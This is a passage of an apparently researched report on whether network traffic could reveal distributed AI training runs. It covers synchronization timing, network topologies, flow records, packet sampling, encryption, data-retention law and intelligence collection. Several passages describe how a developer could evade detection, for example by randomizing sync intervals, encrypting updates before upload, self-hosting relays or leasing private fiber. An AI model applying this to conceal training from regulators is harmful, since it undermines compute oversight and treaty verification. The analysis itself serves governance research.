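More recent work extends the overlap from a few steps to the full round. The average is then out of date when it arrives, because the site has trained for another *H* steps. Delayed DiLoCo applies the old average anyway, which produces a worse model. Eager DiLoCo replaces the site's own part of the average with its newest update, which helps but lets the copies of the model drift apart.

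*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by keeping two versions of the shared weights. The sites train from one version while they exchange the update they computed from the other, and then the two versions swap roles. In tests with models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 16 workers, LACCO had the lowest loss of the methods that overlap communication with training.

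LACCO still starts an exchange every *H* steps, but the exchange can last the whole round. If INTELLECT-1 had worked this way, each site could have sent its 18.6 gigabytes at a steady 65 megabits per second for 38 minutes, instead of at 317 megabits per second for about 8 minutes. The duty cycle would approach 100%, and an observer might see only a brief dip between exchanges. This is a deduction from the algorithm, and a developer with a fast link might still send each update in a short burst.

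*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also overlaps communication with computing. It builds on gossip methods, in which each site mixes its weights with those of a few others instead of waiting for an exact average across all sites. This removes one reason for every site to transfer data at the same time.

### Rounds of different lengths

A developer can also change the number of local steps between synchronizations during the run. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the next interval at the end of each round, based on how far the sites' weights have moved and how similar those movements are. If both measures look normal for the run so far, the controller tries a longer interval. If the movements become less similar, it returns to a shorter one. A 215-million-parameter model trained this way for 50,000 steps synchronized 73 times, compared with 100 for DiLoCo at a fixed interval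 of 500 steps, and reached a slightly lower loss.

This would make the period only somewhat harder to detect. The controller keeps the same interval until something triggers a change, so an observer would probably see one steady rhythm and then a slower one. Analyzing each day's traffic separately would reveal both rhythms, which a spectrum of the entire run would blur.

Irregular timing is a bigger obstacle. In *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026) considered chips that train a model while also answering users' requests. Synchronizing slows the answers, so their scheduler waits for a quiet moment between 128 and 512 steps after the last synchronization, and synchronizes at 512 if none has come. The timing therefore depends partly on user demand. If the two kinds of traffic shared an outside link, the training bursts would tend to fall when the link was otherwise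 quiet. This might make single bursts easier to notice, even though the bursts were no longer regular.

Twelftree and colleagues also tested synchronizing at random times within the allowed range, as a comparison for their scheduler. They report that this made no real difference to the training loss in short runs. They tested only a 135-million-parameter model on one machine with eight GPUs and no long-distance links. If the result holds for larger runs, a developer could hide the period with almost no harm to training.

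If Covenant-72B's rounds in the earlier example still averaged 21 minutes but varied at random in the same proportions, from about 8.5 to 34 minutes, the autocorrelation would never rise above about 0.04 once the shift was longer than a burst. That is within the range that random counts produce. The daily volume would stay the same. The only remaining clue would be that bursts are never less than 8.5 minutes apart, which is much weaker evidence than a sharp peak.

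### Training without a common clock

Decoupled DiLoCo lets each site train at its own speed without waiting for the others. After every step, the site sends a short status message to the central server, containing its step count and how many steps and tokens it has processed since each fragment's last update. The server handles the fragments in turn:

1. It waits for status messages from a minimum number of sites, called the quorum. Most of the experiments used a quorum of one.
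2. It waits a little longer, for a "grace window", so that slower sites can take part.
3. It fetches the fragment from each site that has reported and combines the copies, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text.
4. It sends the result to the sites, which replace their own copies of the fragment when it arrives.

The server adjusts the grace window to the time available. Each exchange has to finish within two training steps. If a step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 1 second and the transfer takes 3 seconds, the server has 2 × 5 − 1 − 3 = 6 seconds to spare and can use some of them for the grace window.

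This makes the timing less regular but not random. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a test on chips of different speeds. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the server synchronized much more often, usually with a single site. Adding the grace window brought more sites into each exchange. The developers also found that the grace window kept the synchronization frequency more consistent than a larger quorum did.

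Each site exchanges one of the model's 24 fragments per step, and the developers wanted these transfers to be equal in size. Dividing the model by layers had left some steps with nothing to send, so they divided it by individual tensors (tables of weights) instead. They assigned the tensors from largest to smallest, adding each to whichever fragment was smallest at the time.

This evened out most of the traffic, but the model's embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, still forms its own fragment, much larger than the others. This causes an unusually large transfer every 24 steps, or every 24 seconds to 2 minutes if a step takes 1 to 5 seconds. One-minute counts can't reveal a period shorter than two minutes, so an observer would need finer measurements. Splitting the table would remove these regular large transfers. The developers tried this and found it competitive, but kept the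 table whole to make the system simpler and easier to debug.

The status messages are also regular, with a site sending one every step. Each contains about 49 numbers, or roughly 400 bytes at 8 bytes per number. INTELLECT-1's "still running" signals are similar and probably more regular than its bursts. To find either, an observer would have to record the times of individual packets and separate these small messages from other traffic on the connection. Much ordinary software also sends small messages at fixed intervals, so finding them wouldn't show that a site was training a model.

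### Timings, totals and traffic

The strongest evidence for bursts comes from INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues plot two hours of each run, showing when the sites were computing and when they were synchronizing, but not how many bytes crossed the links. It is still safe to infer bursts, because the chips were idle while the sites exchanged their updates. The exact shape of a burst is much less certain, especially for Covenant-72B, whose figures conflict.

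He and colleagues measured traffic, but only as a total. AutoLoCo synchronized 27% less often than DiLoCo, and 26.5% less data passed through the network interfaces. Nearly all the traffic must therefore have come from synchronization, with little background traffic between synchronizations. In a separate test, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 workers on different machines. DiLoCo synchronized 65 times in 7.2 hours, an average of once every 6.7 minutes, while AutoLoCo averaged once every 8 minutes.

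The best evidence of smoother traffic from a real run comes from Decoupled DiLoCo, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model at eight sites across four regions of the United States. Each synchronization fit within a single training step. If the sites synchronized one fragment per step, their pauses would have lasted seconds at most, instead of the 20 or 38 minutes in the earlier runs. Judging by their algorithms, Streaming DiLoCo and LACCO should produce level traffic, but only if developers choose links or speed limits slow enough for the transfers to fill the gaps.

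## Which machines exchange the data?

A developer can spread out each exchange until the traffic has no regular timing pattern, but a site's internet provider can still see which addresses the site communicates with. If the site contacts every other participant directly, the provider could list the addresses of everyone in the training run. If the site sends everything through a storage company instead, the provider learns only that a customer uses cloud storage.

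The developers of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B described their connections in some detail, but this section's account of what an outsider would have seen is mostly inferred from how each run worked.

### Rings

INTELLECT-1's ring ran from the United States to Europe, then to Asia and back. Each site sent data to one neighbor and received the same amount from another. An observer on one undersea cable might have seen two addresses exchanging data, with nothing to indicate that a dozen more sites were involved.

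That observer would also have found fewer locations than sites. Jaghouar and colleagues spread the run over at most eight data centers, so at the peak of 14 sites some must have shared a building. If two sites in one building were neighbors in the ring, the data they exchanged stayed inside, and the building sent out no more than a single site would.

All the sites were connected through a Tailscale VPN, which is built on the WireGuard encryption protocol. Jaghouar and colleagues needed the VPN because Gloo, the software library that moved the updates, works only between machines that can reach each other on a private network. They also opened several connections between each pair of sites, which seemed to raise the speed. WireGuard combines everything two machines exchange into one encrypted stream, so an outside observer would probably have seen only one connection between each pair, lasting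 as long as both sites stayed in the run.

Tailscale carried some of the traffic over its own infrastructure. On those routes, an observer near a site would probably have seen Tailscale's address instead of the neighbor's. Tailscale also has to tell each machine how to reach the others, so the company would have known every machine in the network. Jaghouar and colleagues found that the VPN slowed the run, especially between continents, and started writing a replacement for Gloo. A ring without a VPN would connect the sites' public addresses directly, so it would be easier to see.

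The large transfers went around the ring, but each site presumably contacted all the others too. A background program kept measuring the bandwidth between sites and chose the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible. Suppose four sites have these links:

| Link | Speed |
|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 4 Gb/s |
| B–C and A–D | 1 Gb/s |
| A–C and B–D | 0.5 Gb/s |

Only three rings are possible. The slowest link in the ring A–B–C–D runs at 1 Gb/s, and the other two rings both include a 0.5 Gb/s link, so the program picks A–B–C–D. If the B–C link then drops to 0.2 Gb/s, the best choice becomes A–B–D–C, and site B exchanges large transfers with D instead of C.

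An observer who watched only large transfers would therefore need many days to find all of a site's partners. But where the VPN connected sites directly, one site's provider could have collected up to 13 other addresses from the bandwidth tests alone.

Even in this ring, every site sent its "still running" signals to one central point, a master key-value store (a small shared database). The run dropped any site that sent no signal for six seconds. Whoever carried that machine's traffic could have seen every site in the run, though the messages were far too small to show up in a search for heavy users. Each new site also received a long one-way transfer of the model, from a site that might not have been its neighbor in the ring.

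### Storage relays

Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through R2, the file-storage service of the internet company Cloudflare, so their sites never had to contact one another. Each participant uploaded its update to its own space on R2 and gave the others the location and the credentials to read it. In each round, a validator, a machine that scores updates, selected which ones to use, and every participant downloaded those. Lidin and colleagues chose this design partly because participants could upload at different times and didn't need to accept incoming connections.

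A site's internet provider would have seen the updates going to and from Cloudflare, no matter how many participants there were. The connections could also be short, since each upload or download is a separate file transfer.

The ratio of a contributing site's downloads to its uploads is more informative. Because all the updates are the same size, this ratio equals the number of other contributors. It is 19 to 1 with 20 contributors, and about 16 to 1 with the run's average of 16.9. An observer who already suspected that the traffic was training could estimate the number of contributors from a single site's traffic.

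The validator's traffic would also have looked different. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator ran quick checks on every update. If it fetched each update in full, it downloaded about 49 gigabytes per round and uploaded very little.

Cloudflare could have seen all of this, because every update passed through its storage. To avoid that, a developer could rent ordinary servers and run the storage itself, or divide the storage among several companies.

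Covenant-72B also coordinated its participants through Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Lidin and colleagues could count the participants from the ledger's entries, and nobody needed traffic analysis to learn that the run existed. A hidden run wouldn't be public in this way.

### A central synchronizer

In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site exchanges pieces of the model with a central server at every step. Sites contact each other directly only when one has been offline for a long time and needs a current copy of the model. An observer near a site would expect to see a steady connection to one partner, with about as much data going out as coming in.

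The server only combines weights, so it runs on ordinary processors. If it were in a separate building, a regulator who inspected only buildings with AI chips would miss the server, even though all the traffic goes through it.

The center can also be spread across several places. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a server divided into as many parts as there are sites, with the parts exchanging data to compute the average. If a developer puts all the parts in one building, the long-distance traffic forms a star. If each part is next to its own site, that traffic runs between the parts and could look like a ring. Knowing the algorithm therefore isn't enough to predict which addresses will exchange data.

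In a star network, the server can also gain and lose partners on a daily cycle. In one experiment, Google's developers started with four sites and intermittently added up to 12 more to imitate computing power that is available only at certain hours.

### Peer-to-peer exchange

In a peer-to-peer network, sites send their updates to other participants without a storage company or central server in between. Nous Research's Psyche, the network used to train the Consilience model, is peer-to-peer. Lidin and colleagues note that Consilience admitted only approved participants. DeMo sends updates after every training step, so the connections between Consilience's sites probably stayed busy.

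The main drawback of doing without a relay is the extra uploading. With *M* sites and updates of size *U*, each site downloads (*M* − 1) × *U*, as much as it would from a relay. But the sites have to send all of that data themselves, so the average site uploads the same amount. With 20 sites and Covenant-72B's updates, each site would upload an average of 37.8 gigabytes per round instead of 2. On the 110 Mb/s upload connection that Lidin and colleagues assumed, this would take 46 minutes, more than twice as long as the 20 minutes of computing.

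Sites can forward each other's updates, so each one needs to connect to only a few others. Forwarding shifts traffic between sites but doesn't reduce the average amount a site sends, so a site with a fast connection sends more than its share.

A fully connected peer-to-peer run is the easiest kind to map from one place, since any site's internet provider can see the addresses of all the others. Gossip methods expose fewer addresses at a time, but if each site's partners keep changing, an observer who watches long enough would still collect most of them.

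### Pipelines

All the arrangements so far give every site a full copy of the model. A pipeline splits the model by layers, so that each site holds only some of them:

1. The first site runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second site.
2. Each site does the same with its own layers until the last one produces a prediction and measures the error.
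3. Gradients travel back through the sites in reverse order, and each site uses them to update its own layers.

A site in the middle exchanges data with two neighbors, and a site at either end exchanges data with one. The gradients that come back are the same size as the activations that went out, so traffic is balanced if the developer compresses both equally. The traffic continues for as long as the chips are working, because a site can't compute anything until its neighbor's results arrive.

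The startup Pluralis Research has gone furthest with this approach. According to Epoch AI, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers. Its method restricts each layer's activations to a small subspace, so a site can describe them with far fewer numbers, which shrinks the data by up to 100 times.

A typical 8-billion-parameter model passes 4,096 numbers, called activations, between layers for each token, or 8,192 bytes at 16 bits each. A pipeline that processes 10,000 tokens per second would send about 655 megabits per second across each link in each direction. If the activations were 100 times smaller, it would send about 6.6 megabits per second, which an ordinary home connection can handle.

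Larger models make pipelines easier to run. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic but roughly quadruples the computation, so the network has about twice as long to send each byte. Epoch AI credits this "square-cube law" to SWARM, an earlier pipeline method. SWARM also reroutes work around slow or failed machines, so the sites that a given site exchanges data with can change from one minute to the next.

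One run can combine pipelines with rare synchronization. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, well-equipped participants each hold a full copy of the model, while weaker ones share one copy split across a pipeline. The experiments covered models of only 178 million to 1 billion parameters. In a real run like this, some sites would send little data between updates while others exchanged activations constantly, so an observer who had learned one site's traffic pattern might not recognize another's.

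### Private fiber

An internet provider sees none of these patterns if the sites have their own cables. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which uses miles of fiber to connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings and runs them as a single machine. The whole cluster is at one location, so its chips can exchange gradients without using a public network.

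Other companies link sites that are farther apart. SemiAnalysis described three Google sites around Omaha, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, and expected them to form one gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Its method reduces the traffic between them and sends the rest in chunks while the chips compute. If the two sites exchanged a full 16-bit gradient at every step, each would send 680 gigabytes per step. Companies that train this way want dedicated links because the traffic can be so large.

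Smaller companies can now buy such a connection as a product. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that WhiteFibre sells access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart that work as one cluster. The link consists of 12 strands of dark fiber from the network company Zayo. Dark fiber is cable leased without equipment attached, so the customer supplies the lasers and routers. The cable's owner knows where it runs and who leases it, but normally has no equipment that could count packets on it.

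There is less detail about how OpenAI and Microsoft connect their sites. The research notes *multicluster training* mention Microsoft's plans to train across several Azure regions, and quote a paper on power use that describes jobs filling "multiple datacenters in the same grid". The quote suggests that some multi-site training covers fairly short distances.

It is less clear whether Google's 12-billion-parameter Decoupled DiLoCo run used the public internet. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that the run used 2 to 5 gigabits per second of "standard internet connectivity", but that phrase may refer to the speed of the connections rather than their route. The sites belonged to Google, which has its own long-distance network, so the updates may have stayed on that network.

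Private fiber hides traffic well, but it poorly suits the developer in Rahman's scenario. Connecting 34 small sites would take at least 33 leased links, each with a contract and a physical route. Epoch AI considers computing power easy to track when it is in large data centers, even if many of them share a dedicated fiber network, so traffic monitoring would add little there. A developer with two or three modest sites and a single leased cable would be harder to detect.

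### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training, produces a very different traffic pattern. The model generates many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers takes a lot of computing but no exchange of gradients, so machines almost anywhere can do it. These machines receive new weights and send back text.

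INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, is the largest decentralized example that Epoch AI found. More than 800 machines contributed, and those generating answers used four times as much computing power as those doing the training. The imbalance was partly deliberate, because Prime Intellect discarded any group of answers with nearly equal scores, which wouldn't show the model which answer to prefer, and had to generate more.

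Each machine that writes answers receives far more data than it sends. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of the model is about 64 gigabytes. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, so sending 1,000 answers takes only about 40 megabytes. A machine would have to write 16 billion tokens to send as much data as it received in one copy of the model. These figures are calculated from the model's size, and extra data attached to each answer would increase the uploads.

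Sending a full copy of each new version to 800 machines would take 51 terabytes, more than most single servers could comfortably deliver. A developer would probably spread the load over relays or send only the weights that had changed since the last version. Compressed updates could make the downloads much smaller and the traffic less one-sided.

Timing is also looser because, as Epoch AI explains, the machines can keep generating answers with a version of the model that is 2 to 5 training steps old, which gives new weights time to arrive. The machines that generate answers also don't need to contact each other. Most of a run's computing could therefore take place at sites that never send an update and communicate only with the server or relay that supplies the weights. A detector that looked for pairs of sites exchanging equal amounts of data would miss these sites.

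### Who could see a whole run?

The last column of this table is an inference from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | A site's partners for large transfers | Balance of traffic | Outsider best placed to see the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring over a VPN | Two neighbors, or the VPN's relays | Equal | The VPN company |
| Ring without a VPN | Two neighbors | Equal | The provider of the machine that tracks which sites are running |
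| Storage relay | The storage company | One update up, all the others down | The storage company |
| Central server in one place | The server | About equal | The server's host or internet provider |
| Peer-to-peer | A few sites, or all of them | Equal on average | The provider of any fully connected site |
| Pipeline | One or two neighbors at a time | About equal | Probably nobody, unless all the sites share a provider |
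| Private fiber | The developer's other sites | Depends on the training method | Nobody, though the cable's owner knows the route |
| Reinforcement learning | The source of the weights, or a relay | Almost all download | The host of the server or relays that supply the weights |

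## What can network operators and intelligence agencies see?

A network operator can carry every packet of a training run and have no record of it a month later. Operators handle too much traffic to store it, so they keep summaries, which the largest usually make from a small sample of packets. How much they could tell a regulator about a training site therefore depends on what records they keep as well as where their equipment is. The law limits who else can see those records.

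### What a flow record contains

The usual summary is a flow record. Cisco created the best-known format, NetFlow, in the 1990s, and the internet's standards body later developed its ninth version into an open standard called IPFIX. A router groups packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol, counts them, and exports a record for each group. For a site that uploads a 2-gigabyte update (about the size of Covenant-72B's) at 100 Mb/s, the record would look roughly like this:

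| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination address | 192.0.2.10 → 198.51.100.7 | The site and the storage company |
| Source and destination port | 51514 → 443 | Port 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic |
| Protocol | 6 | TCP; 17 would be UDP, which many VPNs use |
| Start and end time | 14:20:00 to 14:22:46 | First and last packet counted |
| Packets | 1,381,000 | |
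| Bytes | 2.07 billion | The update plus packet headers |
| TCP flags | SYN, ACK, FIN | The connection opened and closed within this record |
| Input and output interface | 12 → 3 | The router ports that the packets entered and left by |
| Source and destination network | 64496 → 64511 | The registered numbers of the two networks |

A record covers one direction only. The storage company's acknowledgments get their own record, with up to 700,000 tiny packets.

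The times depend on the router's settings. A router closes a record when a connection has been quiet for a set time (15 seconds by default on many Cisco routers) or open for a set time (30 minutes by default, though many operators choose one minute). With a one-minute limit, the upload above would produce three records, and an operator could build the minute-by-minute counts needed to search for a regular period. With a 30-minute limit, a VPN tunnel that never goes quiet produces one total per half hour, which is too coarse to show a 70-second burst.

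Operators collect these records for their own purposes. In a discussion on the network engineers' mailing list NANOG (2023), one small operator described using them to see where traffic came from and went, so that it could carry less of it over paid transit links. This planning requires totals for each network, and gives an operator little reason to keep individual records for long.

### What sampling preserves

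Examining every packet on a very fast port would overload many routers, so large operators often record only one in 1,000, or fewer. A standard internet packet can carry about 1,448 bytes of data after its headers, so a 2-gigabyte upload takes about 1.38 million packets. Sampling one in 1,000 records about 1,381 of them, and the operator multiplies by 1,000 to estimate the total. The typical error is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of sampled packets, or 2.7% here.

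| Sampling rate | Packets caught | Typical error in volume | Caught per second at 100 Mb/s | Caught per minute if the upload takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,381 | 2.7% | 8 | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 138 | 8.5% | 0.8 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 27% | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The error shrinks further over a whole day. A site with Covenant-72B's schedule makes 68 of these uploads a day, so even sampling one packet in 10,000 is enough to estimate the daily volume to within about 1%.

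Sampling degrades timing information more. An operator that records one packet in 1,000 can still tell which minute an upload began in, and usually which second. But it loses the gaps between neighboring packets and the sequence of their sizes, which many traffic classifiers take as input.

Packet sampling also hides the regular timing of small messages, though not their existence. If each of INTELLECT-1's "still running" signals fit in one packet, sampling one packet in 1,000 would catch about 43 of the 43,200 that a site sent in a day. Those would be enough to show which two addresses were in contact, but too scattered to show that the signals came at fixed intervals.

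### What encryption leaves readable

TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, hides the data and the server's certificate. The addresses, ports and TCP headers stay readable, and the headers include a running count of the bytes sent. An observer can usually read the server's name too, because the connecting machine sends it before encryption begins. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer extension, hides the name if both ends support it.

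A server name can reveal more than an IP address. Server names for Cloudflare's R2 storage normally include the customer's account number. If each Covenant-72B participant used a separate account, an internet provider that read the names could have seen one site fetch files from 19 other accounts every round, even though every connection went to Cloudflare. Ordinary flow records leave out server names, so the provider would have needed equipment that inspects packets.

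QUIC, the protocol that carries the newest version of HTTP, also encrypts most of the transport header. This hides the running byte count, but an observer can add up the packet sizes instead. The server name usually remains readable, because anyone who captures the first packets can derive the keys that protect them.

A VPN leaves the least for an observer to see. With WireGuard, which INTELLECT-1 used, an observer can see two IP addresses, two ports, and the size and time of each packet. WireGuard's handshake is easy to recognize, so the observer would also know that the customer uses a VPN.

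### The site's own internet provider

The provider that connects a site has the best view of its traffic. Every packet to or from the site crosses the provider's equipment, and the provider knows the customer's name and street address. It can measure traffic volume without flow records because its routers count all the bytes on each customer's line. Providers commonly read these counters every five minutes.

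A network provider can see the address at the other end of each connection, but nothing beyond it. If a developer uses a different provider at each site, each provider sees one busy customer, and its only signs of the other sites are any addresses in its records that don't belong to a relay.

How long the records last varies a great deal. The United States has no general law requiring internet providers to keep traffic records, although investigators can order a provider to preserve what it already has for 90 days, and extend the order once. In the EU, privacy law tells providers to erase or anonymize traffic data they no longer need, with exceptions for billing and for national retention laws. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, compare those national laws:

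| Country | Retention of internet traffic data |
|---|---|
| Spain, Poland | 12 months for specified data |
| Italy | 12 months, but effectively 6 years for organized crime and terrorism |
| Ireland | At most 12 months, and only under a High Court order on national security grounds |
| Germany | The obligation exists in law, but Germany doesn't apply it |
| Austria, Slovenia | No general obligation |

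These laws don't guarantee records that would help detect AI training. Police often need to know which customer had a certain IP address at a certain time. The German government's current proposal would require providers to keep source addresses and some port numbers for three months. Those records could identify the customer behind a suspicious address, but they wouldn't show where the traffic went or how much there was.

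The EU has had no common data retention law since its Court of Justice annulled the old one in 2014. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the European Commission is preparing an answer to repeated requests for a new law. Mildebrath and González Vidal think a proposal has become less certain because at least one influential member state has reservations.

EU rules on open internet access also restrict inspection. A provider can use packet headers to manage congestion, but it can't monitor specific content for that purpose. Routine traffic management therefore gives an EU provider a reason to collect volumes and addresses, but not to read server names.

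### Backbone operators

Backbone operators carry traffic between other networks, so one of them could see traffic from several sites in the same training run, though probably only part of it. Each network usually hands traffic to the next at the nearest convenient point, so data from site A to site B may cross one company's backbone while the replies return over another's. Either route can change when prices change or a cable breaks.

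Suppose a run has 14 sites in a ring, and one backbone operator carries a fifth of the routes between them. If the routes were independent, the operator would see the updates on about three of the 14 links on average. It would have a 4% chance of seeing none and practically no chance of seeing them all. Real routes aren't independent, because sites in the same region or with the same provider tend to share them. An operator might therefore see most of the updates from a run whose sites all buy service from its customers, and none from another run.

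An operator that carries only the replies can still roughly estimate how much data went the other way by counting the acknowledgments.

Some traffic never reaches a backbone. Large storage companies often connect directly to internet providers, so an update sent to a nearby Cloudflare facility may cross only the provider's network and Cloudflare's. Backbone operators also can't see traffic on private fiber between sites, unless they sell the capacity and run the equipment on it.

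Backbone operators have the same kinds of records as access providers, but these are typically more heavily sampled and don't name the people at either end. Backbone operators know which network sent them a packet. To find the customer behind an address, an investigator would have to ask that network, which may be in another country and may have already deleted the record.

### Internet exchanges

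An internet exchange is a set of switches where networks hand traffic directly to one another. The German company DE-CIX runs more than 60 of them, which connect over 4,600 networks. DE-CIX (2026) announced that its largest exchange, in Frankfurt, reached a record 19.6 terabits per second during a World Cup match in July 2026. AMS-IX, a separate exchange in Amsterdam, had peaked at 15 terabits per second that April, according to Techzine's *Dutch internet exchange sets new record* (2026).

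An average is more useful than a peak for judging how much a training site would stand out. The Frankfurt exchange carried 48 exabytes in 2025, in DE-CIX's annual figures, which works out at 12.2 terabits per second. Here is how training traffic would compare if all of it crossed that one exchange:

| Traffic | Average rate | Share of Frankfurt's average |
|---|---|---|
| One site at Rahman's upper limit | 40 Mb/s | 1 part in 300,000 |
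| One Covenant-72B site's downloads | 238 Mb/s | 1 part in 50,000 |
| All 34 sites of Rahman's run above 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.36 Gb/s | 1 part in 9,000 |

Nobody could find a training run in the exchange's total traffic. An exchange would have to examine the records for each pair of addresses, and at this scale it might sample only one packet in 10,000 or fewer. Sampling one in 10,000 would still catch about 138 packets from each 2-gigabyte upload, enough to measure the volume between two addresses. It would be harder to decide which of the millions of address pairs to investigate.

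Exchanges also don't see the traffic that large networks swap over private cables, sometimes in the same building. Because exchanges deal with networks rather than the networks' customers, they don't know who rents the server behind an address.

Governments can compel an internet exchange to help an intelligence agency. DE-CIX challenged orders that let Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, copy traffic at the Frankfurt exchange, but the Federal Administrative Court rejected the challenge in 2018. The orders were for foreign intelligence and didn't let German regulators see the exchange's traffic.

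### Storage and relay companies

A storage company sees less internet traffic than a backbone operator, but it sees far more about any training run that uses its service. It can record every transfer, not just a sample, including the account, the file's name and exact size, the time, and the address of the machine at the other end. It can also connect the account to a payment method. How long it keeps these records depends on its policies and the customer's settings.

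Encryption usually protects a file only until it reaches the storage company, which can technically open an update unless the developer encrypted it before uploading. The contents (in Covenant-72B's case, a list of positions and 2-bit values) would be much stronger evidence of training than any traffic pattern. A developer who wanted secrecy could encrypt the updates first with ordinary software. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a provider can't hand over content it is unable to decrypt, but that account details and connection records remain available.

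How much a VPN company can see depends on the VPN's design. Tailscale, for example, knows which machines belong to a network but doesn't hold the encryption keys for their traffic, so it can't read what passes through its relays.

But an investigator has to know which company to ask, and that company may be in another country. Within the EU, a new regulation has made cross-border requests easier. Since August 18, 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence in a criminal case. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, the EU's expert group on data access warned that such orders work only if the data still exist.

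### Flow records for sale

Anyone who wants to see across many networks at once can buy flow records. Vice reported that the American security company Team Cymru gets them from internet providers in exchange for information about hacking threats. 404 Media's *U.S. Counterintel Buys Access to the Backbone of the Internet* quotes a government procurement record that describes more than 550 collection points around the world and at least 100 billion new records a day. Team Cymru's website now advertises over 400 billion connections a day (Campbell 2026, *Behind the Panels*).

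One tool built on this kind of data supposedly covers more than 90% of the world's internet traffic, according to 404 Media's *U.S. Nuke Agency Buys Internet Backbone Data*. Even if that is true, the data must leave out a large share of individual connections, through sampling, missing networks, or both. With roughly 6 billion people online, 400 billion connections a day is about 67 per person, and opening a few web pages can create that many. A site that sends gigabytes every 20 minutes is more likely to appear in a sample than someone reading the news, but only if a network on its route supplies data.

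Agencies bought this data largely because it was convenient. In the documents that 404 Media obtained, a Pentagon counterintelligence agency complained that answers from the National Security Agency (NSA) could take days. It also judged that placing its own collectors around the world would cost much more than buying the data. Other buyers include the Army, the FBI and the IRS.

The documented uses mostly start from an address that an analyst already suspects. Analysts look up a hacker's server, see what else contacted it, and sometimes trace the connections through a VPN. This approach would suit an investigator who had found one training site and wanted to find the rest, but it is less suited to searching the whole internet for unknown sites. In September 2026, Team Cymru reported finding private gateways that used pooled credentials to reach AI models such as Claude, but those machines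 were using finished models rather than training them.

The NSA confirmed in January 2024 that it buys flow records too. In a letter quoted by KEYT, then-director Paul Nakasone wrote that the records relate to "wholly domestic internet communications" as well as to connections with one end abroad. The agency's statement in Nextgov's *NSA illegally purchases Americans’ internet data without a warrant, senator says* (2024) sounds narrower. It limits data involving American addresses to connections with one foreign end, or with a foreign intelligence target at one or both ends. Both descriptions can be true if the domestic connections all involve a foreign target, such as a hacker using an American server. On that reading, traffic between an American developer's sites in Ohio and Texas would fall outside the limits. The NSA also said it buys the data for cybersecurity, which doesn't obviously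 include looking for AI training.

### Foreign intelligence collection

Intelligence agencies can also tap the cables directly. In 2013, The Guardian reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that Britain's GCHQ copied traffic from undersea cables and kept the content for three days and the metadata for 30. On those cables, 30 days of metadata would have covered most of INTELLECT-1's 42-day run. These figures are 13 years old, and the current ones are secret.

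The best-documented surveillance power in the United States is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies require American communications companies, including backbone operators, to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Agencies pick individual targets by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, and had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They don't need a court order for each target, but they have to choose the target before collecting, so Section 702 is poorly suited to finding a training run that nobody suspects yet.

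Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders stay valid until they expire, and the surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year authorization in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives March 17, 2027 as the last day. Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, possibly through the annual defense bill, a plan that Baratta (2026) criticizes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. As of November 18, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

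If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target of surveillance inside the United States, which requires showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A state-run laboratory would probably qualify, but a private foreign company quietly training above a treaty limit might not. Collection outside the United States under Executive Order 12333 doesn't depend on Section 702, so the lapse doesn't affect it.

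British law allows bulk collection more openly. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence agencies can get warrants to intercept communications in bulk, mainly those with at least one end overseas, and to obtain metadata in bulk from telecoms companies. A minister issues each warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The government can also order companies to keep internet connection records, which show the services a customer's device connected to, for up to 12 months.

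Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to let the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency ask which customers used a particular internet service during a particular period. For detecting AI training, this may matter more than the power to tap cables. An investigator who knew that a training run used an obscure relay could ask which British customers had connected to it. If a large storage company ran the relay, the list would be too long to be useful.

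### Could a regulator use any of this?

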